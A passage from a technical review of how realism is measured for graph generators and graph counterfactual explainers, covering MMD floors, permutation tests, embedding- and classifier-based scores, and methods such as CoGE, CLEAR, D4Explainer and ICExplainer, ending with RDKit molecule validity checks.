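5. Run a permutation test and report its p-value.
6. Repeat the measurement on subsamples to see whether there are enough graphs.

### Finding the floor

O'Bray and colleagues use the distance between training and test graphs as the floor. Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, instead split the dataset in half and use the distance between the halves. For rectangular grids, their floor for the degree distance was 0.000065. A partly trained GRAN scored 0.000032, below the floor, so the degree distance cannot distinguish its grids from real ones. For counts of four-node patterns, the floor was 0.018 and the best generator scored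 0.037, still above the floor.

A second reference point shows what a bad result looks like. Touat and colleagues compared Watts–Strogatz graphs with a fresh sample from the same model and with purely random graphs. The clustering distance was 0.0013 for the fresh sample and 1.35 for the random graphs. GRAN's best result, 0.075, was much closer to the fresh sample's distance than to the random graphs', but still nearly 60 times the fresh sample's.

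Some papers, such as *Flowette* (2026), which is also about graph generation, divide the distance by the floor. Krimmel and colleagues object that such ratios are hard to interpret when the two distances come from samples of different sizes. The floor can also be zero, as it was for the clustering distance on their tree-shaped "lobster" graphs, which leaves the ratio undefined. Reporting the distance and the floor separately avoids these problems.

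For counterfactuals, the floor should use real graphs of the same class and in the same numbers as the main comparison. For example, if an explainer produced 60 non-mutagenic counterfactuals and the reference set has 200 molecules, one can repeatedly draw separate groups of 60 and 200 real non-mutagenic molecules and record the range of distances between them.

Even a perfect explainer may not reach this floor, because good counterfactuals lie near the border between the classes. In experiments by Samoilescu and colleagues, the nearest-instance method scored badly even though it returned real inputs. This suggests a fairer comparison, which is to find the nearest real graph of the target class for each input and measure how far this set of graphs lies from the rest of that class. A counterfactual set at a similar distance is no more unusual than real graphs near the border.

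### Perturbing real graphs

O'Bray and colleagues used four perturbations: deleting edges, adding edges, rewiring edges so that one end attaches to a different node, and adding new connected nodes. A probability controls the strength of each perturbation. Deleting edges with probability 0.1, for example, leaves about 90 out of 100.

In a sparse graph, adding edges with a given probability makes far more changes than deleting them with the same probability. In a molecule with 30 atoms and 32 bonds, a probability of 0.1 deletes about three bonds but adds about 40, because there are 403 unbonded pairs. For counterfactuals it is clearer to fix the number of edits. The test should concentrate on the range in which explainers work, often only a few edits per graph, because a distance that responds only after half the bonds are gone is useless for judging one or two edits.

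To compare settings, O'Bray and colleagues calculated the correlation between perturbation strength and distance. The best settings gave strong correlations, while the worst often gave none, or even negative ones with clustering coefficients. They suggest choosing the setting with the highest correlation for the perturbation that matters most in the domain, or the highest average correlation if no perturbation stands out.

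They mainly used Pearson's correlation, which is highest when the distance grows linearly with damage. Thompson and colleagues prefer Spearman's rank correlation, which measures only how consistently the distance increases with damage. That seems the better criterion here, since the tenth edit need not add as much distance as the first.

Krimmel and colleagues split the real graphs in half and perturb only one half, so the measured distance starts at the distance between two samples of real graphs. If the perturbed graphs are copies of the reference graphs, the distance starts at zero, which makes small changes look easier to detect than they are.

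Random edits test whether the distance reflects the amount of damage, but not whether it reflects the kind. To test the kind for molecules, one can apply equal numbers of edits that follow chemical rules and edits that break them, then check whether the rule-breaking group lies further away. A degree histogram would fail this test on acetone, because the impossible molecule and cyclopropanone were equally distant.

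### Running a permutation test

The floor gives a sense of scale, and a permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance as large as the observed one. Call the observed distance $T_0$. Pool the real graphs and the counterfactuals, shuffle them, divide them into two groups of the original sizes and compute the distance again. Repeating this $B$ times gives $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and the p-value is

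$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_0\}}{1 + B}.$$

If nine of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the observed one, $p = 10/1000 = 0.01$.

The test can't detect a difference in the ring-and-path example, however different the sets are, because there are only six ways to divide four graphs into a first and a second pair. For set B, the real division and the same division with the pairs swapped give the largest distance, so the exact p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With four graphs in each set, there are 70 divisions and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.03.

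The test assumes that, if both sets came from the same distribution, any graph could equally well have belonged to either. Several counterfactuals of the same input violate this assumption because they resemble each other, so it is safer to keep one per input. The original inputs should still stay out of the reference set. If the analyst picks the width that gives the largest MMD, they have to repeat that search in every shuffle. Testing three descriptors gives three chances of a false alarm, so the threshold for each should drop from 0.05 to about 0.017.

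A low p-value shows that the sets differ but not whether the difference matters. With thousands of graphs, the harmless tendency of counterfactuals to lie near the border is enough to produce a low p-value. A high p-value from a dozen graphs is equally weak evidence of realism. The p-value therefore has to be reported with the distance and the floor.

### How many graphs are enough

Krimmel and colleagues drew samples of 8 to 4,096 graphs from larger collections, 100 times at each size. With 20 to 40 graphs, the usual size of test sets for synthetic benchmarks, bias made up most of the biased MMD estimate. The unbiased estimate varied too much between samples to rank generators reliably. The researchers recommend using the unbiased estimator with more graphs and reporting how much the result varies across subsamples.

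Thompson and colleagues found that a degree-based MMD needed only about nine graphs to tell real graphs from random ones. The two results are compatible because random graphs are very easy to recognise. Ranking two decent explainers is much harder and needs far more graphs.

Counterfactuals and held-out graphs of the target class are often scarce. If which explainer is closer to the data changes between subsamples of the available graphs, the evaluation is inconclusive.

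### Embeddings from graph neural networks

A graph neural network can supply the descriptors in place of histograms, and Thompson and colleagues showed that it doesn't need training. With random weights, it still combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so graphs with different neighbourhoods tend to get different vectors.

Scores of this kind were tested on six datasets. One group of experiments made graphs less realistic by rewiring edges or mixing in random graphs. Another reduced variety by replacing graphs with typical members of their cluster or removing whole clusters. The table shows the average rank correlation between the amount of damage and the score, where 1 is ideal.

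| Score | Less realistic graphs | Less variety |
|---|---|---|
| MMD on degrees | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MMD on clustering coefficients | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Fréchet distance on untrained embeddings | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| MMD with RBF kernel on untrained embeddings | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Precision and recall combined, untrained embeddings | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Degrees and clustering coefficients were excellent at detecting random damage but poor at detecting lost variety. Counts of four-node patterns, another standard descriptor, did poorly at both, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.49. The RBF kernel on untrained embeddings did well at both. It also detected randomised atom and bond types in molecules, which the standard histograms ignore. In the largest runs it took about two minutes, compared with about 30 hours for the clustering MMD.

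Precision, in the last row, is the share of generated graphs that lie close to a real one, and recall is the share of real graphs that lie close to a generated one. "Close" to a graph means within the distance from that graph to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set. Precision matters more for counterfactuals because they do not need to cover the whole target class.

Researchers disagree about whether training the network helps. Thompson and colleagues found almost no difference between untrained networks and ones trained to classify graphs. *Evaluating Graph Generative Models with Contrastively Learned Features* (Shirzad, Hassani and Sutherland, 2022) reports more reliable scores from networks trained contrastively, which means they learn to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same graph and different vectors to different graphs. The difference in training task may explain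 the disagreement. The paper also gives examples of graphs that network embeddings cannot distinguish and others that substructure counts cannot distinguish, so embeddings do not make descriptors redundant.

Embedding-based scores also depend on the embedding's settings. Touat and colleagues found that when every node started with the same feature or a random one, instead of its degree, their scores ranked the two weaker generators in the opposite order to the one suggested by visual inspection of the grids. Embeddings therefore need the same floor and perturbation tests as histograms.

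### Classifiers that tell real graphs from generated ones

Another approach trains a classifier to distinguish the two sets. If it cannot do better than guessing, the sets are indistinguishable as far as that classifier and its descriptors go. Krimmel and colleagues turned this idea into a score called PolyGraph Discrepancy (PGD). They divide both sets in half, compute a descriptor for every graph and train a classifier on one half. On the other half, they use the probability $D(x)$ that the classifier gives to "real" to calculate

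$$J = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\log_2 D(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\log_2(1 - D(x))].$$

The score is $\sqrt{J}$, or 0 if $J$ is negative. It estimates a lower bound on the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose the classifier is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time on both real and generated graphs. Then $J = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.53$ and the score is 0.73. At 60% confidence and accuracy, the score is 0.17.

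Krimmel and colleagues repeat this for several descriptors, use cross-validation on the training half to pick the descriptor that best separates the sets, and report its score on the other half. The classifier is TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data that needs no tuning. This method has no kernel width to choose, and its scores for different descriptors share one scale.

In a test on planar graphs, only 3% of GRAN's graphs were valid, unique and new, compared with 80% for the diffusion model DiGress. Yet MMDs with the total variation kernel placed GRAN closer to the real graphs on all four descriptors. PGD placed DiGress closer, with a score of 0.467 against 0.995 for GRAN. When the researchers varied the number of steps DiGress used to generate a graph, PGD had a correlation of 0.99 with the share of valid graphs, against 0.71 to 0.83 for the MMDs.

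PGD still needs a baseline measured between two sets of real molecules. Between training and test molecules, it was 0.002 for the GuacaMol collection but 0.21 for MOSES, whose test set deliberately contains molecules with different core structures. Two sets of real molecules can therefore differ substantially. DiGress scored 0.37 on MOSES, which looks less bad given the baseline of 0.21.

A classifier should work well for detecting counterfactuals that share one small defect. For example, real molecules hardly ever contain an atom with five neighbours if hydrogen atoms are included. A classifier could recognise impossible molecules from the five-neighbour bar of the degree histogram alone, whereas the MMD averages that bar with all the others. But a harmless shared feature, such as lying near the class border, can also push the classifier's score towards 1.

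PGD needs several hundred graphs, and its results became mostly stable only above about 256. With 92 protein graphs per sample, the standard deviation for one generator was 0.115, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 on the large synthetic datasets. The molecular descriptors work only on chemically valid molecules, so Krimmel and colleagues filter out the invalid ones first. An evaluation of counterfactuals would have to report the share discarded, because the discarded molecules include the worst failures.

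In *Beyond MMD*, Romano, Grassia and Mangioni (2025) trained a classifier to place graphs of the same type close together and graphs of different types far apart. They used five real types, such as social and biological networks, and five synthetic ones. They then trained two generators, GRAN and a diffusion model called EDGE, on each real type and checked where the classifier placed the generated graphs. It placed only 3% of GRAN's infrastructure networks among real infrastructure networks and 83% among biological ones, even though the MMDs were low (0.011 for clustering and 0.029 for spectrum).

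They conclude that MMD is inadequate, but the evidence is mixed. For networks of brain connections, the classifier put all of EDGE's graphs in the wrong class, but the MMD was also high for clustering (0.874) and the spectrum (1.146), although the other values were below 0.07. Reporting each descriptor separately would have revealed the problem. Without a floor, it is also unclear whether 0.011 and 0.029 are low. The classifier has no option for "none of these types", so it has to assign even a strange graph to one of them. It classified only 57% of real social networks correctly.

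### Use on counterfactuals so far

Most of this work concerns graph generators. Thompson et al., Krimmel et al. and Romano et al. tested their methods only on generated graphs and on real graphs, some of them deliberately perturbed. Krimmel et al. suggest extending PGD to other domains in future work. Even for generators, MMD on descriptors remains common, as in *FLAGG* (2026).

Chen and colleagues applied descriptor-based MMD to graph counterfactuals with the Gaussian earth mover's kernel, so their results depend on the kernel settings described above. De Sanctis and colleagues used graph embeddings, but mainly to compare each counterfactual with its own input, which does not test realism. *GCFX* (2026) looks for a few counterfactuals that explain a model's overall behaviour. It evaluates them by changed predictions, the share of inputs they cover and edit distance, none of which compares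 them with a reference set.

Outside graphs, *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses the unbiased MMD to judge how plausible counterfactuals are, and *DifCluE* (2025) uses the Fréchet Inception Distance for images. For graphs, an evaluator can apply untrained embeddings or PGD to counterfactuals without changing the formulas, but would have to calibrate them first because the published tests edited graphs at random. An explainer chooses its edits to change a prediction, and the resulting graphs tend to lie near the border between classes.

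## Generating graph counterfactuals that stay close to the data

A search that can add or delete any edge can produce almost any graph, including unrealistic ones, so researchers have tried to restrict it. The strictest approach accepts only graphs that already exist. Other explainers generate the counterfactual with a model trained on real graphs, which either decodes it from a compressed representation or repairs a noisy copy of the input.

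### Using a real graph

*Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2020) argues that explanations should use only graphs that fit the training distribution. Its example is a GNN that detects cliques, groups of nodes in which every pair shares an edge. A common way to find the edges behind a prediction is to delete each one and measure how much the output changes. Here, the edge with the largest effect was not part of any clique. Deleting it split the graph in two, and the GNN had been trained only on connected graphs.

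CoGE explains a GNN's prediction for a graph by comparing that graph with real ones, and it never runs the GNN on an edited graph. It finds the ten most similar graphs from the other class and the ten most similar from the same class. It measures similarity using an earth mover's distance between the node vectors that the GNN computes for each graph. All nodes start with equal weight, and CoGE adjusts the weights to bring the graph closer to the other class and further from its own. Nodes that have counterparts in their own class but not in the other lose weight, and these nodes form the explanation.

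Faber and colleagues tested CoGE on random trees with either cycles or cliques attached. When the graph contained cycles, 78% of the edges that CoGE ranked highest belonged to a cycle, compared with 39% for deletion and 41% for random guessing. For cliques, the figures were 99% for CoGE, 86% for deletion and 58% for random guessing. Deletion was no better than chance at finding cycles, although the GNN classified 99% of the test graphs correctly.

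CoGE marks important nodes but doesn't produce a counterfactual. The simplest way to get one from real data is to return the nearest graph with the desired prediction. Abrate and Bonchi used this as a baseline in *Counterfactual Graphs for Explainable Classification of Brain Networks*. For each person's brain network, they found the closest correctly classified network from the other class.

In the autism data, the final edited counterfactuals were a median of 4 to 134 edges from the input, depending on the classifier, while the nearest real network was about 1,000 edges away on average. In a second dataset, on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, the nearest real network was about 2,250 edges away.

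The networks in the autism data have about 665 edges each, so two that differ in 1,000 edges share only about 165. Such a counterfactual is realistic, but it does not isolate what the prediction depended on, because most of the differences probably have nothing to do with autism. The dataset has only about 50 children in each class, which makes a close match unlikely.

A compromise is to start from the nearest real network and edit it back towards the input. *Counterfactual Explanations for Graph Classification Through the Lenses of Density* tested this on brain networks. The search undoes some of the differences between the two networks and keeps the result if the classifier still predicts the other class. Its counterfactuals were much closer to their inputs than the other methods' were. However, they were mixtures of two people's networks rather than real networks, and the search did not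 check whether such mixtures were plausible. With molecules, undoing half of the differences could easily leave atoms with too many bonds.

### Editing through a learned latent space

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses each graph into a list of numbers, called its latent code, and a decoder network that turns a code back into a graph. Training also keeps the codes close to a simple distribution called the prior, usually a bell curve. Ideally, every code in the region the prior covers then decodes to a plausible graph, and small changes to a code make small changes to the graph.

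Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CLEAR*, trained a VAE to produce counterfactuals directly. Its encoder takes a graph $G$ and the desired class $y'$ and produces a code $Z$, from which the decoder builds the counterfactual $G'$. The training loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[d(G, G') + \alpha\, \ell(f(G'), y')\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z \mid G, y') \,\|\, p(Z \mid y')\big).$$

The first term penalises distance from the input, and the second penalises a prediction other than $y'$. The KL term measures how far the distribution of codes is from the prior.

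An ordinary VAE learns what real graphs look like because its decoder is trained to reconstruct them. CLEAR has no real counterfactuals to reconstruct, so Ma and colleagues replaced reconstruction with the first two terms of the loss. No part of the loss therefore compares $G'$ with real graphs of the target class. Ma and colleagues also did not measure a distribution distance, and they named closeness to the data as a topic for future work.

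The CLEAR paper did test one aspect of realism, whether the counterfactuals respect a known dependency in the data. In its synthetic graphs, adding edges to one group of ten nodes should reduce the number of edges in a second group. CLEAR's counterfactuals followed this rule 65% of the time, compared with 52% for random edits and 14% for CF-GNNExplainer, which can only delete edges. About a third of CLEAR's counterfactuals still broke the rule. CLEAR took about 0.01 seconds per counterfactual, compared with 25 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer, because it does not run a new search for each graph.

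Hansen, Pegios and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Counterfactual Explainable AI via Latent Space Traversal*, kept the classifier out of the VAE's training. Their VAE only learns to rebuild real molecules, including atom and bond types. To explain a prediction, they encode the molecule as $z_0$ and move the code in small steps:

$$z_{i+1} = z_i - \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_i, y'), \qquad L(z, y') = -\log f(\mathrm{dec}(z))_{y'} + \lambda \lVert z \rVert.$$

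Each step makes the classifier more confident in $y'$, while the second term keeps the code from growing too large. The search stops when the prediction changes.

Because of this separation, training does not reward the decoder of Hansen and colleagues for exploiting the classifier's weaknesses. CLEAR's decoder can learn to exploit them because it is trained to change the classifier's prediction. The code can still move to places where the decoder performs badly, and Hansen and colleagues warn that a code far from those of all training graphs may not produce a reasonable graph.

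They compared the method with three simple alternatives on three molecule datasets. In the AIDS dataset, the label records whether a molecule is active against HIV. Each cell gives the average edit distance from the input, followed by the flip rate.

| Source of the counterfactual | AIDS | Mutagenicity | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| decoding a random code | 63, 83% | 65, 52% | 60, 49% |
| nearest training molecule with the desired label | 19, 33% | 28, 44% | 41, 58% |
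| decoding the average code of the ten nearest such molecules | 48, 100% | 41, 41% | 43, 51% |
| moving the input's code | 36, 98% | 51, 92% | 53, 100% |

Moving the code changed almost every prediction, but the edits were large. On NCI1, where the average molecule has about 30 atoms and 32 bonds, the counterfactuals were only slightly closer to their inputs than randomly generated graphs were.

The real molecules were closer to the inputs than the generated ones, unlike in the brain data, but they often failed to change the prediction. Hansen and colleagues selected them by true label, and the classifier got many of them wrong, since a non-mutagenic molecule that closely resembles a mutagenic one is hard to classify. Abrate and Bonchi avoided the problem by also checking that the prediction changed, which can increase the distance to the nearest acceptable graph but not reduce it.

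Hansen and colleagues did not compare their counterfactuals with a reference set, so their experiment does not show how realistic the counterfactuals are. Bechtoldt and Bender doubt that a continuous latent space suits molecules at all, because the rules of chemistry are strict and a bond either exists or does not.

### How D4Explainer adds and removes noise

Diffusion models work directly on a graph's edges rather than in a latent space. Jialin Chen and colleagues used this approach in their 2023 graph explainer, D4Explainer, and Linmao Chen and colleagues extended it in 2026 with ICExplainer.

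D4Explainer first adds noise to the graph. In step $i$, every pair of nodes switches from "edge" to "no edge", or the reverse, with probability $\beta_i$. The probability $\bar\beta_t$ that a pair differs from its original state after $t$ steps satisfies

$$1 - 2\bar\beta_t = (1 - 2\beta_1)(1 - 2\beta_2)\cdots(1 - 2\beta_t).$$

Two noise steps that each switch a pair with probability 0.1 give a combined probability of 0.18, not 0.2, because a pair that switches twice returns to its original state. At a combined probability of 0.5, every edge is equally likely to be present or absent, whatever the original graph was. Even light noise disrupts a molecule badly. With 30 atoms, 32 bonds and $\bar\beta_t = 0.05$, it removes one or two bonds and adds about 20 false ones on average.

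A neural network then takes the noisy graph, the original node features and the noise level, and predicts the probability that each pair of nodes has an edge in the clean graph. It does this in one step, whereas many diffusion models remove noise in a long series of small steps. D4Explainer samples the counterfactual $\tilde G$ from these probabilities.

The training loss has two parts, $L = L_{\text{dist}} + \alpha L_{\text{cf}}$. For an original graph $G_0$ with predicted class $c$ and noisy versions $G_t$,

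$$L_{\text{dist}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1 - 2\bar\beta_t + \tfrac{1}{T}\Big)\log p_\theta(G_0 \mid G_t), \qquad L_{\text{cf}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - f(\tilde G)_c\big).$$

The distribution loss $L_{\text{dist}}$ is low when the network assigns high probabilities to the edges of $G_0$ and low probabilities to all other node pairs. The flip loss $L_{\text{cf}}$ is low when the classifier no longer predicts $c$. It is 4.6 if the classifier gives $c$ a probability of 99%, and 0.1 if it gives 10%. The flip weight $\alpha$ sets how much the flip loss counts relative to the distribution loss.

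D4Explainer explains a new graph by adding noise to it, running the network once and sampling the edges. Because the noise is random, repeating this gives different counterfactuals for the same input. An explanation for the Mutagenicity dataset (called "Mutag" in the paper) took 0.03 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer, although D4Explainer has to be trained first. D4Explainer changes only edges, so it cannot replace an atom or turn a single bond into a double one.

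Jialin Chen and colleagues summarised the flip rates at ten modification ratios, from 0 to 0.3, as a single score between 0 and 1. D4Explainer scored highest on seven of eight datasets, including Tree-Cycle, where it scored 0.92 and CF-GNNExplainer scored 0.81. On Mutag, CF-GNNExplainer scored slightly higher than D4Explainer, with 0.80 against 0.77.

### What the distribution loss rewards

Despite its name, the distribution loss rewards the network for rebuilding the input graph, and an exact copy would get a perfect score. Jialin Chen and colleagues write that this loss keeps the counterfactual close to the original graph, so it partly acts as an edit penalty.

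Realism comes indirectly, from training one network to repair every graph in the training set. When noise has destroyed part of a graph, the network can fill the gap only by learning which edges usually occur together. This works best when there is a lot of noise, because with little noise the network can copy most of what it receives. The weighting used by Jialin Chen and colleagues includes the factor $1 - 2\bar\beta_t + 1/T$, which is largest without noise and falls to $1/T$ at $\bar\beta_t = 0.5$, so it favours graphs with less noise. Linmao Chen and colleagues use the same factor and describe it correctly, but Jialin Chen and colleagues state that their weighting emphasises the noisier graphs.

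The distribution loss also does not depend on the target class. For a mutagenic molecule, it favours counterfactuals close to the mutagenic original. Only the flip loss favours moving away from it, and that loss depends entirely on the classifier, whose output is unreliable on unfamiliar graphs. D4Explainer can complete a real cycle in Tree-Cycle, but its loss does not require the new prediction to come from a real motif.

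Bechtoldt and Bender use classifier-free guidance to steer generation towards the target class. They train a diffusion model on graphs labelled with the property it should aim for, such as the class, so that it learns what graphs with that property look like. The model also learns to work without the label. During generation, it makes predictions with and without the target label, and exaggerating the difference between them steers the graph towards the target. GDCE-I, the method they later used to retest D4Explainer, also uses this guidance.

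### What ICExplainer adds

Linmao Chen and colleagues argue that D4Explainer does not always capture the variety of real graphs. ICExplainer keeps its noise process, the same type of network and nearly the same losses, but adds a latent code. An encoder summarises the original graph as a code $Z$, and the network that removes the noise receives $Z$ along with the noisy graph. The combined loss is

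$$L = L_{\text{dist}} - L_{\text{inf}} + \lambda L_{\text{pred}}, \qquad L_{\text{inf}} = \mathbb{E}[\log p(A \mid Z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(Z \mid X, A)\,\|\,p(Z)\big).$$

$L_{\text{inf}}$ is high when the adjacency matrix $A$ can be recovered from the codes $Z$ and the codes stay close to their prior. $X$ contains the node features, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the flip loss $L_{\text{pred}}$. The published formula has a plus sign in front of $L_{\text{inf}}$, which must be a misprint, because training with it would make the codes less informative.

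The code $Z$ describes the input, not the target class, so its most direct effect should be to help the network recover the original graph when noise has hidden most of it. The results fit this, since ICExplainer changed fewer edges than D4Explainer. On MUTAG it changed 4.9% of the edges, against 10.4% for D4Explainer, and on Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset with grids attached to a tree, it changed 8.1% against 27.3%. ICExplainer also had a higher flip rate on both datasets, 84% against 68% on MUTAG and 94% against 88% on Tree-Grid.

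The flip weight must be chosen carefully in both methods. ICExplainer worked best with $\lambda$ between about 0.005 and 0.1. Jialin Chen and colleagues chose similar values of $\alpha$ for D4Explainer, from 0.001 on Mutag to 0.1 on Tree-Cycle, and none above 0.01 for molecules.

Setting the flip weight $\lambda$ too high harmed ICExplainer's results on BA-2Motifs, which Linmao Chen and colleagues attribute to aggressive edits. This is plausible, but such edits usually make it easier to change a prediction. A large flip weight might also make training unstable or cause the network to overfit the training graphs. Measuring the MMD at each value of $\lambda$ would help distinguish these explanations.

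### The MMD results

To test whether their counterfactuals were realistic, both groups measured the MMD between the counterfactuals and the original graphs for degree, clustering coefficient and spectrum, then added the three distances. Jialin Chen and colleagues compared ten explainers, using the Gaussian earth mover's kernel. Most of the others, including SAExplainer and GradCam in the table, were designed to find the edges that support a prediction, so the researchers turned them into counterfactual explainers by keeping only the least important edges. The table shows the two lowest sums for each dataset, along with the sum for CF-GNNExplainer.

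| Dataset | Explainer | Degree | Clustering | Spectrum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutag | SAExplainer | 0.0940 | 0.0032 | 0.0412 | 0.1384 |
| Mutag | D4Explainer | 0.1172 | 0.0000 | 0.0244 | 0.1416 |
| Mutag | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.1172 | 0.0000 | 0.0380 | 0.1552 |
| BBBP | D4Explainer | 0.0530 | 0.0000 | 0.0331 | 0.0861 |
| BBBP | GradCam | 0.0699 | 0.0026 | 0.0384 | 0.1109 |
| BBBP | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.0870 | 0.0001 | 0.0393 | 0.1264 |
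| NCI1 | D4Explainer | 0.1006 | 0.0000 | 0.0353 | 0.1359 |
| NCI1 | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.1224 | 0.0001 | 0.0404 | 0.1629 |
| BA-3Motif | D4Explainer | 0.1028 | 0.0265 | 0.0517 | 0.1810 |
| BA-3Motif | CF-GNNExplainer | 0.1669 | 0.0366 | 0.0531 | 0.2566 |

D4Explainer had the lowest sum on three of the four datasets, but SAExplainer was slightly lower on Mutag.

Linmao Chen and colleagues compared six explainers on four datasets, and ICExplainer had the lowest sum on all of them. PGExplainer and ProxyExplainer also look for the edges that support a prediction, and the researchers deleted those edges to obtain counterfactuals. The next table shows ICExplainer and D4Explainer, plus the closest competitor where it wasn't D4Explainer. The researchers call the Tree-Cycle dataset Tree-Circles.

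| Dataset | Explainer | Degree | Clustering | Spectrum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Circles | ICExplainer | 0.0383 | 0.0071 | 0.0390 | 0.0844 |
| Tree-Circles | PGExplainer | 0.0468 | 0.0000 | 0.0767 | 0.1235 |
| Tree-Circles | D4Explainer | 0.0852 | 0.0056 | 0.0492 | 0.1400 |
| Tree-Grid | ICExplainer | 0.1291 | 0.0000 | 0.0321 | 0.1612 |
| Tree-Grid | D4Explainer | 0.1819 | 0.0002 | 0.0362 | 0.2183 |
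| BA-2Motifs | ICExplainer | 0.0487 | 0.0007 | 0.0318 | 0.0812 |
| BA-2Motifs | ProxyExplainer | 0.0359 | 0.0109 | 0.0528 | 0.0996 |
| BA-2Motifs | D4Explainer | 0.0608 | 0.0038 | 0.0365 | 0.1011 |
| MUTAG | ICExplainer | 0.0962 | 0.0000 | 0.0667 | 0.1629 |
| MUTAG | ProxyExplainer | 0.0886 | 0.0007 | 0.0789 | 0.1682 |
| MUTAG | D4Explainer | 0.1793 | 0.0006 | 0.0515 | 0.2314 |

### How far the MMD results support the claims

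The main weakness of both tables is that the reference set contains the graphs the explainers started from. An explainer that returned every input unchanged would have an MMD of zero and beat every method in both tables. The comparison therefore favours small edits, as FID does when researchers compare edited images with their originals. ICExplainer makes smaller edits than D4Explainer on all four datasets, so its lower distances could reflect edit size rather than greater realism. Splitting the test graphs, as split FID does with images, would help separate these two effects.

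Unequal flip rates cause a related problem. SAExplainer has the lowest sum on Mutag, but its flip score was only 0.30, compared with 0.77 for D4Explainer. The fairest comparison in the first table is between D4Explainer and CF-GNNExplainer on Mutag and NCI1, where they changed predictions about equally often. D4Explainer had a lower spectrum distance on both datasets and a lower degree distance on NCI1, while the degree distances on Mutag were identical. This is modest evidence that D4Explainer produces more realistic graphs than an explainer that only deletes edges.

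Neither table includes a floor, the distance between two sets of real graphs, so the scores are hard to interpret. On BBBP, D4Explainer had a spectrum distance of 0.033, and the other nine explainers, including one that chose its edits at random, scored between 0.038 and 0.040. If two samples of real molecules also differ by about 0.03, D4Explainer is as good as real data on this descriptor. If they differ by 0.001, all ten explainers are far from realistic and the descriptor hardly distinguishes between them.

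The clustering distances are mostly close to zero, as expected for molecules, with two extreme exceptions in the first experiment. CXPlain, another of the adapted methods, had a clustering distance of 1.27 on Mutag, which accounts for 86% of its sum. The random method had 1.98 on NCI1, close to the maximum of 2. CXPlain's counterfactuals came from deleting edges, which cannot create triangles, so its value probably reflects a problem in the calculation, perhaps because the software mishandled graphs that had lost all their edges.

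A single value can also decide a ranking. On MUTAG, PGExplainer had by far the lowest degree distance of the six explainers (0.0025), but its spectrum distance of 1.074 moved it from first to last when the distances were summed.

Even without outliers, the sum has no clear meaning because the three distances have different scales and the degree distance usually dominates. For example, it makes up about three quarters of D4Explainer's sum on NCI1. On MUTAG, ICExplainer has the lowest sum, although two explainers have lower degree distances and three have lower spectrum distances. Its sum is only 0.005 lower than ProxyExplainer's, and the table does not show how much the values vary between runs.

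The sum can also hide differences in clustering. On Tree-Circles, ICExplainer and D4Explainer had clustering distances of 0.007 and 0.006, while the other four methods were all below 0.001. Both distances are small, but these two methods can add edges, so they may have created triangles that the original data do not contain.

Tree-Circles and Tree-Grid are each one large graph with labelled nodes, so the comparison uses the neighbourhoods of individual nodes as its graphs. Overlapping neighbourhoods share many edges, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate graphs would.

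### Whether the two Mutag datasets are the same

D4Explainer's 0.1416 on Mutag and ICExplainer's 0.1629 on MUTAG may come from different datasets, so they don't establish that D4Explainer, the older method, is better. Jialin Chen and colleagues tested D4Explainer on 4,337 molecules with an average of 30 atoms. For ICExplainer's dataset, Linmao Chen and colleagues cite a 1991 chemistry paper by Debnath and colleagues, which is the usual reference for the older collection of 188 molecules.

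That citation does not show which dataset was used, because Faber and colleagues cite the same paper for a "MUTAG" dataset with 4,337 molecules. The number of graphs identifies the dataset more reliably than its name or citation.

D4Explainer's sum was 0.1416 in the first experiment and 0.2314 in the second, an increase of more than 60%. The increase could come from differences in the molecules, classifier, kernel width or number of graphs. It is much larger than the difference between D4Explainer's 0.1416 and ICExplainer's 0.1629, so those two numbers cannot be used to rank the methods.

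## Checking domain rules and testing with a second classifier

An explainer that learns from real graphs can still return an impossible molecule or exploit a flaw in one classifier. A distribution distance may miss both problems, because an MMD averages over the whole set and its usual descriptors ignore atom and bond types. Two further checks test each counterfactual individually: whether it obeys the hard rules of its domain, and whether a separately trained classifier also makes the new prediction.

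### How RDKit checks a molecule

For molecules, researchers usually run the first check with RDKit, often by converting the graph to SMILES, a notation for writing a molecule as a line of text. RDKit then runs a series of steps called sanitization. According to its documentation, most steps calculate properties or tidy up the structure, but some raise an error if the molecule breaks a rule.

The valence step adds each atom's bond orders (1 for single, 2 for double, 3 for triple) to the number of hydrogens specified for it, if any. The total may not exceed 1 for hydrogen and fluorine, 2 for oxygen, 3 for nitrogen, 4 for carbon or 6 for sulphur. Another step rewrites aromatic rings as alternating single and double bonds. It raises an error if this is impossible or if an aromatic bond lies outside a ring.

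An earlier clean-up step in RDKit prevents some false alarms. Some files draw a nitro group as a neutral nitrogen with double bonds to both oxygens, which gives the nitrogen five bonds. RDKit rewrites the group with a positive charge on the nitrogen and a negative charge on one oxygen. The nitrogen then has four bonds, which is allowed because a positively charged nitrogen may form as many bonds as carbon.

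Users can switch off some or all of RDKit's sanitization steps. Landrum (2025) showed in *Sanitization options and molecule parsing* that RDKit then accepts a fluorine atom with two bonds. An evaluation therefore needs to state its settings and the share of real molecules that pass. Bechtoldt and Bender found that 97.6% of the real molecules in Mutagenicity passed, but only 89% of those in Benzene, a dataset labelled by whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. Benzene's source data include at most 25 atoms per molecule, which cuts through some aromatic rings.

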